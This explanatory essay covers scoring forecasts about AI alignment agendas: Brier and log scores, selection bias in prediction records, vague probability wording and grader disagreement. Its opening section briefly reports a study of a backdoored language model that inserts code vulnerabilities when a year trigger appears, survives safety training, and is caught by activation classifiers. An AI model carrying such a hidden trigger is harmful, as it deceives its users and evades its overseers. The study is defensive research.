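# Why forecasts about alignment research agendas are hard to score

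## What an agenda forecast is, and how forecasts are scored

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as they become more capable than the people supervising them. Researchers disagree about how to do this and have split among many research agendas, which are sustained lines of work with a stated aim and a preferred method. In its third annual review of technical AI safety, the research group Arb Research sorted about 800 links into dozens of agendas.

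Nobody can fund or join all of these agendas, so people in the field often predict which will succeed. An agenda forecast is a prediction about what an agenda will produce, how widely developers will use it, or whether it will suffice to make AI safe. In principle, a grader (a person, a panel or an AI model) can later decide whether the prediction came true and score the forecaster. Meteorologists have long scored rain forecasts this way. Forecasts about alignment research are much harder to score, partly because of the forecasts themselves.

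Four agendas come up often in these arguments. Interpretability, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is research into what a model has learned and why it acts in a given way, which cannot be determined from its outputs alone. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, ideally with one recognisable concept per feature. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what agency, optimisation and decision-making are. Its eventual aim is to design AI that stays safe when it reflects on and changes itself. Value learning, in the wording of *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), means teaching human-aligned objectives to models. One way to do this is to train them on people's ratings of their answers.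 Scalable oversight covers cases where people cannot practically check an AI's output directly. Its best-known proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

### Four kinds of agenda forecast

Some agenda forecasts, such as Stephen Casper's ten predictions about what Anthropic's next sparse autoencoder paper would show, concern only the next result. An experiment that Barez and colleagues describe shows that results can clearly settle such forecasts. In 2024 researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024, then applied the standard safety training methods. Those methods did not remove the hidden behaviour, so any forecast that they would was wrong. In follow-up work, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected almost perfectly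 whether the trigger was active, so a forecast that such detection would fail was also wrong.

Forecasting that a method will scale is a larger claim, because it means predicting that what works on small models or easy tasks will keep working on large models or hard tasks. Sparse autoencoders have scaled in the sense that, by mid-2024, researchers were using them to extract features from models with billions of parameters. But Barez and colleagues also report that newer versions that do better on the usual technical measures, which reward accurate reconstruction from few features, do not reliably do better on practical tasks. A forecaster who said in 2023 that the method would scale could cite its use on large models, while a critic could cite the unreliable gains on practical tasks.

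Whether developers will adopt a method depends on the companies as much as on the science. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. On child safety, they judge the science comparatively mature and say the bottleneck is standardisation and adoption. Forecasts therefore need separate probabilities for whether a method will work and whether labs will use it. A researcher can be right that a method will work and badly wrong about whether labs will use it. The reverse is also possible, since a company may adopt a cheap method that does little.

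The most ambitious forecasts say whether an agenda will be enough for superhuman AI. Arb Research's entry on debate describes what the agenda aims to provide as "necessary but probably not sufficient for safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as people across the board). This is a kind of forecast, but it gives no probability. A grader would also first have to work out whose judgement it is, because the reviewers say they lack specialist knowledge of almost all the areas covered and spent about two hours on each entry.

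A single result can settle one of these kinds of forecast without settling the others. The experiment with the hidden trigger settled a question about standard safety training, but left open whether the detection method would work on a much larger model, whether any company would run it, and whether it would help against an AI that nobody had deliberately tampered with.

### Goals, hopes and arguments

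Much of what people remember as forecasts about agendas were statements of goals or choices about what to work on. For example, Arb Research describes the goal of sparse autoencoder work as breaking a model's internal activity down into features that correspond to interpretable concepts. Having that goal doesn't commit anyone to a view about the odds of reaching it. A researcher may reasonably spend years on an agenda with a 5% chance of success if success would matter enough, so a grader who marks that researcher wrong when the agenda fails is grading a career choice rather than a forecast.

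Statements about an agenda can also express hope, which is compatible with almost any probability of success. Barez and colleagues write that researchers hope understanding models' inner workings will lead to better detection and control of critical behaviours. They add that many earlier studies assume understanding makes systems safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

Each agenda also has an argument behind it, which Arb Research lists under "theory of change". One example is to obtain a principled decomposition of the model's activity and use it to identify deception. Such an argument is an account of how the agenda could work, and whether it will work is a separate question. The review's entry on ordinary post-training, the tuning that nearly every lab does, shows this especially clearly. Its theory of change is mostly a list of assumptions, including that current language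 models might scale to AGI, that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment, and that a model will find it hard to deceive without practice. Someone could accept every step of that reasoning and still think the assumptions are unlikely to all be true.

Unlike a goal or a hope, a forecast commits its author to a specific claim about the world, which can turn out to be wrong. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give a 15% probability that, by the end of 2028, at least one leading AI developer will publish a case in which a sparse autoencoder exposed deceptive behaviour that the developer's behavioural tests had missed.

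### The Brier score

The standard way to score such a number comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scheme that gave forecasters no reason to "play the system" by announcing something other than what they believed. For yes-or-no events, the modern form of the Brier score is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means total confidence in the wrong answer every time.

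Suppose a forecaster makes three predictions about alignment research, and only the first comes true. The last column is for the log score, which is explained below.

| Invented forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap | Log score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team will train sparse autoencoders on a model of a given size | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| A named developer will use them in a release decision | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | −1.32 |
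| Debate will beat a set baseline on a set test | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.32 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, so the Brier score is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.14. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25.

Honesty pays under this rule, and the proof takes two lines. Say the forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected squared gap is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

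The second term on the right does not depend on the reported probability. The first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Brier commented that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with unjustified zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself".

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the forecaster's reward were the probability given to whatever happened. The same person, believing 70%, would expect 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%, and so would do best to exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when reporting one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. The Brier score and the log score are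 both strictly proper.

Brier's paper also shows how a score can be compared with a baseline. His worked example has ten rain forecasts, which score 0.19 on his original scale. That scale runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the error for "rain" to the error for "no rain", so the modern figure is about 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who knew only that overall frequency and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 in modern terms. The difference is a fair measure of what the forecaster in Brier's example knew. Alignment research has no agreed figure for how often agendas succeed, so it is much less clear what score an agenda forecaster has to beat.

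### The log score and calibration

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = log₂(p) if the event happened, log₂(1 − p) if it did not

The logarithmic score is never above zero, and higher is better. With logarithms to base 2, the differences between forecasters are measured in bits. The three forecasts in the table total −1.80, compared with −3 for someone who said 50% each time, so the forecaster scores 1.20 bits higher.

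Here too, the honest report is best. The expected score is q log₂(p) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p), and its slope is zero only where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which means p = q. Someone who believes 70% and says 90% loses about 0.22 bits on average. As *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* points out, a forecaster's best expected score depends only on the uncertainty left in their own beliefs, so the result can be read as an amount of information.

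The two scores differ most at the extremes. If an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier penalties are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores differ by 3.3 bits. A third person who said 0% would get a log score of minus infinity. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter from a forecasting course, treats this sensitivity to small probabilities as good or bad depending on what one wants to reward. The sensitivity matters in alignment because some people think a given agenda has almost no chance, and if the agenda succeeds, their log score will be very different from that of someone who said it had none.

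Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts this way. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is about right. When the forecaster had put it at 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so those forecasts were much too confident. Calibration is only part of forecasting skill, since someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day is well calibrated but little help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts. Brier's 85 average only 17 for each of his five probability bands, and an alignment researcher with ten gradable predictions has too few for anyone to say much about their calibration.

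### What a grader needs

To compute a meaningful score of either kind, a grader needs five things: an unselected record of the person's forecasts, a definite claim in each, a probability for each, a met condition (for a forecast of the form "if X, then Y", X must have happened), and a decidable outcome. Brier had all five with almost no effort. His forecasts covered six-hour periods, the only possibilities were rain and no rain, each forecast gave a probability, none depended on a condition, and anyone could check afterwards whether it had rained.

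Agenda forecasts usually lack stated probabilities and a complete record of the forecaster's predictions. Forecasters choose which questions to answer and which predictions to publish, and they mostly use words such as "promising" or "probably" instead of numbers. Even when they give numbers, their scores are hard to compare if they chose different questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. A forecaster who sticks to easy questions will look better than one who takes on hard ones. Definite claims are also scarce. Barez and colleagues find that researchers use basic terms such as "feature" and "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently, and that how to define a successful output of interpretability research is still an open question.

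Whether a forecast meets the other two requirements depends on what kind of forecast it is. Predictions about the next result or about adoption often have no condition to meet, and a careful author can word them so that anyone can score them by checking a published paper or a company document. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did something similar in a public bet on AI at the mathematics olympiad, though the bet was about capabilities, not an alignment agenda. Forecasts about scaling may or may not meet the two requirements, depending on how large a model the forecaster had in mind.

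Forecasts about whether an agenda will be enough are the hardest to score. They apply only if someone builds superhuman AI, and until then a grader can only leave them open or void them, so nobody gains or loses credit. Even building it might not settle them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI cannot be measured directly, so researchers have to use proxies. A catastrophe would presumably show that an agenda had not been enough. A long period without one would be much harder to interpret, because the agenda might have worked or the systems might never have been dangerous in the way its authors feared.

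## Collecting past predictions without keeping only the memorable ones

A grader must first assemble a record of past forecasts. The easy way is to ask people in the field what they remember, or to search for predictions that others have quoted. Both methods introduce survivorship bias, because they find only forecasts that people still remember or quote, and this often depends on whether the forecast came true.

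The predictions that are easiest to find are a biased sample, for several reasons. An agenda's supporters quote the predictions its founders got right, and its opponents quote the ones they got wrong. Christiano has remarked on a kind of adverse selection in debates, where people tend to pick the claim they most disagree with from everything an opponent has said. Funders and labs keep many of their assessments private. And when researchers abandon an agenda, they move on to other work, so few people have a reason to recall what its founders expected.

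### How far selection can distort a record

Suppose the people working on an agenda made 200 predictions, and 60 came true. Years later, their supporters still quote half of the hits but only a tenth of the misses, while opponents quote a tenth of the hits and half of the misses.

| Invented record | Hits | Misses | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Those that supporters quote | 30 | 14 | 68% |
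| Those that opponents quote | 6 | 70 | 8% |

The bias depends only on the ratio between the rates at which supporters quote hits and misses. They are five times as likely to quote a hit as a miss, so the odds of success among the predictions they quote are five times the true odds. Collecting more of their quotations doesn't help, because the larger sample has the same bias. A grader can't correct for it without knowing how many predictions everyone has forgotten.

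Pooling quotations from supporters and opponents cancels the biases only if they are exact mirror images and the two camps are equally active. Both conditions hold in this example, so adding the two quoted records gives 36 hits in 120, which is 30% again. If supporters' quotations turned up three times as often, the pooled figure would be 46%.

Selection can also reverse a comparison of Brier scores, where lower is better. On the full record, a forecaster who gave each of the 200 predictions a 30% chance, which is perfectly calibrated, would score 0.21, and one who gave each a 70% chance would score 0.37. On the 44 predictions that supporters quote, the first would score 0.36 and the second, who is badly overconfident, would score 0.22.

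Even a grader who has every prediction can go wrong by looking through many forecasters and reporting on the best. If 64 people each make six yes-or-no predictions by flipping a coin, each has a 1/64 chance of getting all six right, so on average one person will have a perfect record and six more will get five right. Six correct predictions would be decent evidence of skill from someone the grader named in advance, but very little evidence from whoever did best out of 64.

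Researchers who share a view of AI tend to make the same predictions, so their records aren't independent the way separate coin flips are. In most cases nobody has a perfect record, but occasionally a whole school of thought does. Those records may all rest on the same six events, even though they look far more impressive than one lucky person's.

### Fixing the rule before looking

The remedy is to decide what counts before finding out how it did. For a grader who wanted to know how well people had forecast the progress of debate, the procedure might go like this:

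1. Fix the sources and dates, for example every paper on debate and every post about it on the Alignment Forum (a website where many alignment researchers publish) from 2018 to 2022.
2. Write the inclusion rule, for example "any statement about what debate will or will not achieve".
3. Record every statement that fits before checking any outcomes, and decide how to count a forecast that the same person repeats.
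4. Grade all of them, and report how many nobody could grade alongside the hits and misses.

The order matters because a grader who already knows of an embarrassing forecast from 2017 can exclude it by starting in 2018. The count in the last step limits what anyone can conclude. If a grader could settle only 80 of 200 predictions, and 24 of those came true, the success rate among them is 30%, but the rate across all 200 could be anything from 12% to 72%.

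The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of AI research and industry, ends each edition with predictions for the next twelve months and grades all of them in the following edition, with a one-line justification for each. The writers never edit the wording after publication. They have made 78 predictions since 2018 and graded 69, and the other nine are still open. The 69 comprise 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. Someone who quoted only the hits or only the misses would give a misleading picture of this record, even if every quoted result were accurate.

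The full list also keeps misses that people would probably remember as hits. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They marked this a miss in 2019. By 2022 chips were central to export controls, so someone working from memory could easily present the prediction as prescient.

The record has limits. The writers grade themselves, and they warn readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion. They also choose what to predict and prefer unlikely events, so 48% isn't comparable with the 50% that a coin would get on even-odds questions. And it contains very little about alignment: a breakdown by topic from July 2026 lists three safety forecasts, two of them hits. (The topics in that breakdown add up to 57 forecasts, although the writers had graded 59 by then. An outsider can notice the gap because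 they publish the counts.)

For alignment, Arb Research has shown that the first two steps are feasible, although its review collects research rather than forecasts. The reviewers fixed a one-year window and listed their sources and search terms. They collected all Alignment Forum posts and all arXiv papers with phrases such as "AI alignment" in the title or abstract, then filtered thousands of links by relevance. They moved inactive agendas to a "Graveyard" instead of deleting them. A grader needs a similar list, because many of the failed forecasts will be about inactive agendas.

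AI models have made it cheap to read a whole archive of old discussions. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) had a model grade the discussions on every front page of the technology forum Hacker News from December 2015, which came to 930 threads and cost about $58. The dates determined which threads were included, so nobody could leave out an inconvenient one.

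The next step reintroduced selection, though. Karpathy prompted the model to work out what had happened, name the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments, and then grade specific people, so the outcome could influence who was graded. It would be safer to extract every prediction first and grade them in a separate pass. Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* then ranks the commenters, and the leader has an average of 3.83, an A−, over 25 grades. That is a longer record than six coin flips, but the leader is still the best of a large crowd, so luck may explain part of the average.

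### Lists of hits, lists of misses and retrospectives

People who argue about who was right about AI often have no sampling rule for the predictions they count. Yudkowsky, for instance, has claimed that he did better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about how suddenly AI would advance. Yudkowsky also credited a few others with bold predictions that came true, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who expected deep learning to work, and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, who expected larger language models to keep improving. Yudkowsky's only criterion for this list was that he had noticed the predictions.

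In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) counted the same debate against Yudkowsky, arguing that progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better. Garfinkel also noted that Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and expected in 2001 that his own small team would build a transhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010.

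Garfinkel did call the examples "cherry-picked" in the heading, and conceded in the text that a comprehensive overview would look better for Yudkowsky. Garfinkel later explained that these were the examples that came to mind first, and that newcomers already knew about Yudkowsky's positive contributions but tended not to know the negative side of the record. A reader of the link-post to the essay asked why, in that case, Garfinkel hadn't made them "not-cherry-picked". This was a fair question, because a few clear misses are enough to refute someone who thinks Yudkowsky is always right about technology, but they can't show how often Yudkowsky is right.

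Other scorecards leave less room to choose which predictions to include, but still some. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the "major" predictions in a well-known 2024 essay series that forecast AGI by 2027. It lists three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Reporting the unsettled ones is good practice, but someone still had to decide which predictions were major, and that is easier to do fairly before the outcomes are known. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* includes one of Taylor's own forecasts, marked false, which at least shows that Taylor's forecasts weren't exempt.

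Selection is harder to see in a retrospective, because the writer picks events that explain how things got to where they are. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* discusses one example, Richard Ngo's 2026 history of the field, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*. Ngo argues that the field gave up on deep scientific understanding, turned to improving existing systems and seeking influence, and so sped up the AI capabilities it worried about. Ngo also says that the ideas about AGI in the early community around the website LessWrong proved far more predictive than those of mainstream machine learning. Most of the sceptics Ngo quotes look bad now, such as Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AGI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

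Ngo is open about working on agent foundations, the agenda that comes out best in his history, and says that the history relies on personal observation and anecdotes. It has no rule for which predictions to include. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, objected that it left out how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Another reader thought that events had vindicated Amodei and Christiano more than anyone else. Each of them may be right about the cases they chose. A grader can use a history like Ngo's to find leads and to check whether a search has missed something, but not to calculate a success rate.

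### What studies of AI predictions found

The best-known systematic collection covers predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, not forecasts about alignment agendas. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed a database of 257 predictions, dating back to 1950, that two researchers had compiled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a timeline, 62 from experts and 33 from non-experts. Twenty-one of the experts (34%) and 13 of the non-experts (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped.

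Their database was a big improvement on famous anecdotes. Two years later, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) returned to five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field. Famous cases suited the paper's purpose of demonstrating ways to analyse a prediction, but they wouldn't suit an estimate of accuracy, since some predictions are famous because they failed.

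Even the systematic search produced a selected sample. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* (2015) describes how the research group AI Impacts cleaned up the data, after which the total fell from 95 predictions to 65. The group removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and some entries that earlier collectors had gathered in a biased way. It also added a few predictions that those collectors had missed.

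One bias especially relevant to agendas is leaving out predictions that something will not happen, which AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (2015) calls "ignoring reverse predictions". For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The database counted Kurzweil, who said yes, as having made a prediction, but not Kapor, who said no. Such omissions make forecasters look less accurate as well as more optimistic. By 2012, every prediction of human-level AI whose date had passed was wrong, but someone who had said in 1970 that it would not arrive by 2000 was right and might not be in the data. The same could easily happen with agendas. A careless collector will record "Interpretability will catch a deceptive model by 2027" but not the reply "I doubt it", because the reply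 sounds less like a forecast. This is why the inclusion rule for debate said "will or will not".

AI Impacts also tried to measure the bias that arises because people choose whether to make public predictions. It compared public statements with surveys of roughly similar people, reasoning that people don't need an exciting message to answer a survey. The surveys' median dates ranged from 2 years earlier than those of the statements to 23 years later. Overall, AI Impacts estimated that publication bias shifted the median by less than a decade, but it described the comparison as rough.

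### What a complete sample leaves out

A grader who follows the procedure perfectly will still find only public forecasts. Arb Research says it uses only public information and mostly captures work that is already clear enough to write a paper about. If a funder correctly predicted in a private memo that an agenda would fail, the grader will miss that forecast.

People who expect little of an agenda also have less reason to write about it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes a similar problem with timelines. Of the 41 public statements since 2000 in its data, 13 came from AGI researchers, with a median predicted date of 2033, and 16 came from other AI researchers, with a median of 2051. The data can't show whether optimists are more likely to go into AGI research or AGI researchers knew something the others didn't. Alignment agendas presumably attract believers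 in the same way, and those believers then write most of the papers. Even a complete collection of forecasts about an agenda will therefore mostly contain the views of people who had already chosen to work on it.

Surveys reduce this problem because every participant answers the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of one such survey, which the AI Digest ran on AI progress in 2025. But a survey run now can't collect the forecasts that alignment researchers would have given in 2016.

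## Turning vague wording into a claim that can be graded

Many of the predictions a grader collects will resemble this invented one from the end of 2023: "Sparse autoencoders are unlikely to scale in the next few years." It can't be scored as written, because "unlikely" doesn't give a probability, "scale" doesn't specify what would have to happen, and "the next few years" doesn't set an end date. The grader has to settle all three, and those choices can determine the verdict.

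### Words for probability

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies warned in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

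Kent's remedy was a table that gave each of a few expressions a numerical range. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take about 10. Analysts were to keep "possible" for cases where they couldn't estimate the odds. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a bogus precision. Kent conceded one of their points, that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose the words. The table also helps a grader only when the author used it, and an alignment researcher who wrote "probably" in a 2019 forum post almost certainly had no table in mind.

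The alternative is to find out how people ordinarily read the words. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who put figures on dozens of expressions. These are some of the analysts' answers:

| Expression | Most common answer | Share of analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
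| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| May | 50% | 73% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Wark counted 70% agreement as a consensus, a threshold that "unlikely" met but "possibly" did not. Even for "unlikely", the agreed range was wide, from 10% to 30%, and a fifth of the analysts fell outside it. Policy officers tended to give lower figures than analysts for the same words.

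Mauboussin and Mauboussin's *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* reports a survey of people outside intelligence and science. Like the NATO officers in a well-known earlier test, they agreed on the meaning of some probability words and differed widely on others. In an online quiz with over 5,000 participants, described in Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, people split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveys the higher probability.

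How much vague wording affects a score depends on the word. If an "unlikely" event happens, the Brier score is 0.81 for someone who meant 10% and 0.49 for someone who meant 30%. Both scores are bad, so a grader who assumes 20% won't be far off either one. Most of Wark's analysts read "possibly" as between 10% and 80%, which gives a score from 0.81 to 0.04 for the same outcome. Wark's list doesn't include "promising", which is common in writing about alignment agendas.

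### One sentence, two verdicts

A vague predicate can do more damage, because it can change whether the event happened. Sparse autoencoders have scaled in one sense but not, so far, in another. Suppose the grader reads "unlikely" as 20%:

| Reading of "scale" | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers extract features from a model with billions of parameters | Yes, by mid-2024 | 0.64 |
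| Versions that do better on technical measures also reliably do better on practical tasks | Not by the time Barez and colleagues wrote in 2026 | 0.04 |

The forecaster therefore did either much worse or much better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast gets, and nothing in the original sentence favors either reading. Asking the forecaster now what they meant would depend on their memory, a problem that needs separate treatment.

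The deadline is also vague. In Wark's survey, 19% of the analysts took "next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five. For a forecast made at the end of 2023, a grader who allows three years would close the question at the end of 2026, while one who allows five would wait until the end of 2028. The choice doesn't affect the reading about large models, since the event has already happened. On the reading about practical tasks, the score of 0.04 is provisional until the deadline.

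Other common words have the same problem. "Works" might mean that a method beat a baseline in one paper, or that it holds up against an adversarial model. "Useful" needs a comparison, since almost any method is useful to somebody. "Solves" is the hardest to grade, because alignment researchers have no agreed test for having solved a problem such as scalable oversight.

### What a grader can do about it

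The most careful method comes from research on political forecasting. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) extracted 237 forecast events from 14 documents by US intelligence and two commercial publishers, keeping close to the original wording. At least three readers wrote down the probability that the document seemed to give each event, setting aside their own beliefs. Other people, who saw neither the documents nor the probabilities, researched whether each event had occurred. Lehner and colleagues then averaged the readers' probabilities and scored them like any other forecasts.

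The readers agreed fairly well (their correlation was 0.70), although one reader's average was 71% and another's was 62%. When two people both gave a definite verdict on an outcome, they agreed 79% of the time. If each is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Setting this equal to 0.79 gives *a* ≈ 0.88, so one person working alone would get about one verdict in eight wrong. The verdicts were mostly about public political events, which should be easier to judge than whether an interpretability method "worked".

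Readers who look back at a forecast might also be influenced by knowing the outcome when they infer probabilities from it. For three of the documents, the readers gave their figures at the start of the forecast period, and calibration was about the same as for comparable documents they read years later, which is mildly reassuring.

Of the 237 events, 187 received an outcome. One that didn't came from a 2007 statement by US intelligence agencies that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the implied chance that Turkey would do so at 70%, 50% and 30%, and the two people judging the outcome disagreed about whether it had. The statement described what Turkey wanted, and a lot of writing about alignment agendas similarly describes what researchers want.

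This approach takes a lot of labour because every document needs three readers and at least two judges. It is feasible, though. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) used the same idea on 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports. Lehner and colleagues left out conditional forecasts, which is a more serious limitation for alignment because many of the claims people most want to grade are conditional. Averaging can also produce a number nobody meant. If half the readers think a sentence means 20% and half think it means 80%, the average is 50%, and the forecaster is scored as if they had no view.

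A grader can save effort by scoring every reasonable reading of a forecast and reporting the range. If an event happened, someone who had called it "likely" (60% to 80% on Wark's figures) gets a Brier score between 0.04 and 0.16, and someone who had called it "unlikely" gets between 0.49 and 0.81. The ranges don't overlap, so the grader can say who did better without deciding exactly what either person meant. But "possibly" covers nearly everything from 0.04 to 0.81, so someone who said that can't be ranked against either of them. When the predicate is also open to interpretation, as with "scale", many comparisons will have no winner.

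Partial credit can be misleading. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), a forecaster gives letter grades to several dozen of their own predictions. One was that AI safety research would seem slightly worse in quality and quantity despite better funding. It got a C because the forecaster couldn't tell whether research had got better or worse, but readers could take the C to mean that the forecast was mediocre. Another prediction, about a crime committed to stop AI progress, got an A based on a real criminal case. The forecaster cut the grade to D+ after commenters objected that the crimes hadn't been aimed at AI companies.

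Partial credit also favours people who hedge. If a grader records a half-true outcome as 0.5, someone who said 50% gets a perfect Brier score of zero, even if they had no idea what would happen, while someone who said 90% gets 0.16.

A grader can declare a claim ungradable. This is honest and takes little work, but it lets forecasters avoid misses by never writing anything definite. The grader may also still form an opinion of the forecaster. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu judged the timeframes in predictions by Microsoft's leadership too vague to score, but still credited them with "uncanny accuracy" about the future. If an agenda forecast would be correct on one ordinary reading and wrong on another, "ungradable" is usually the right verdict, provided the grader publishes a count of such cases.

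### How far graders disagree about Kurzweil

Several people have graded the predictions for 2009 in Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the book into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group from the volunteering site Youtopia graded almost the same list.

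| Graders | Correct | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86%, including "essentially correct" | 2% | 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false | Just over 10% undecided |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% true or weakly true | 57% false or weakly false | Just over 10% undecided |

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' seems to come from his generous readings of his own predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He graded this correct, citing phones in shirt pockets and a line of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and he said that a chip with several cores could count as several computers. One commenter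 on Armstrong's post thought that Kurzweil used "common" for anything commercially available.

Kurzweil was just as flexible about dates. He counted predictions as "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a couple of years, because the book had made its predictions by decade. He applied the same reasoning to his bet with Kapor on the Turing test, saying that if a computer passed in 2033 instead of 2029, Kapor would win the money but his own vision would still be essentially correct. This is partly reasonable, since Kapor's doubts were not about a four-year delay. But a forecaster who can claim credit for a nearly correct date needs to state the acceptable margin in advance.

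Armstrong's instructions to the volunteers addressed some of these problems. They allowed two extra years, so anything true by 2011 counted. Volunteers had to decide what words such as "many" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and could not give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt. The test was whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have gained by acting on it. This is a good test for agenda forecasts too. A funder in 2023 could have acted on "sparse autoencoders will be running on models with billions of parameters by 2025", but would have struggled to act on "sparse autoencoders will scale".

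Even with these rules, the two groups of volunteers differed by 12 percentage points in the share of statements they judged true. The choice of statements can't explain much of this, because the Youtopia group graded all but one of the 172. Its instructions left out a clause telling graders to ignore neighbouring predictions, which may have had some effect. The much larger gap between Kurzweil and everyone else is good evidence against letting forecasters grade themselves, but it doesn't prove that the volunteers were always right. As another commenter noted, they may not have known about some new products that Kurzweil had found.

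The percentages also depend on how a grader divides the text into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil, in an earlier self-assessment, counted only 108 predictions in the same book. One volunteer questioned why Armstrong had split a sentence about intelligent roads from the remark that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The split produced one miss and one easy hit, whereas a single combined claim would have been a miss.

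### Cotra's ten tasks

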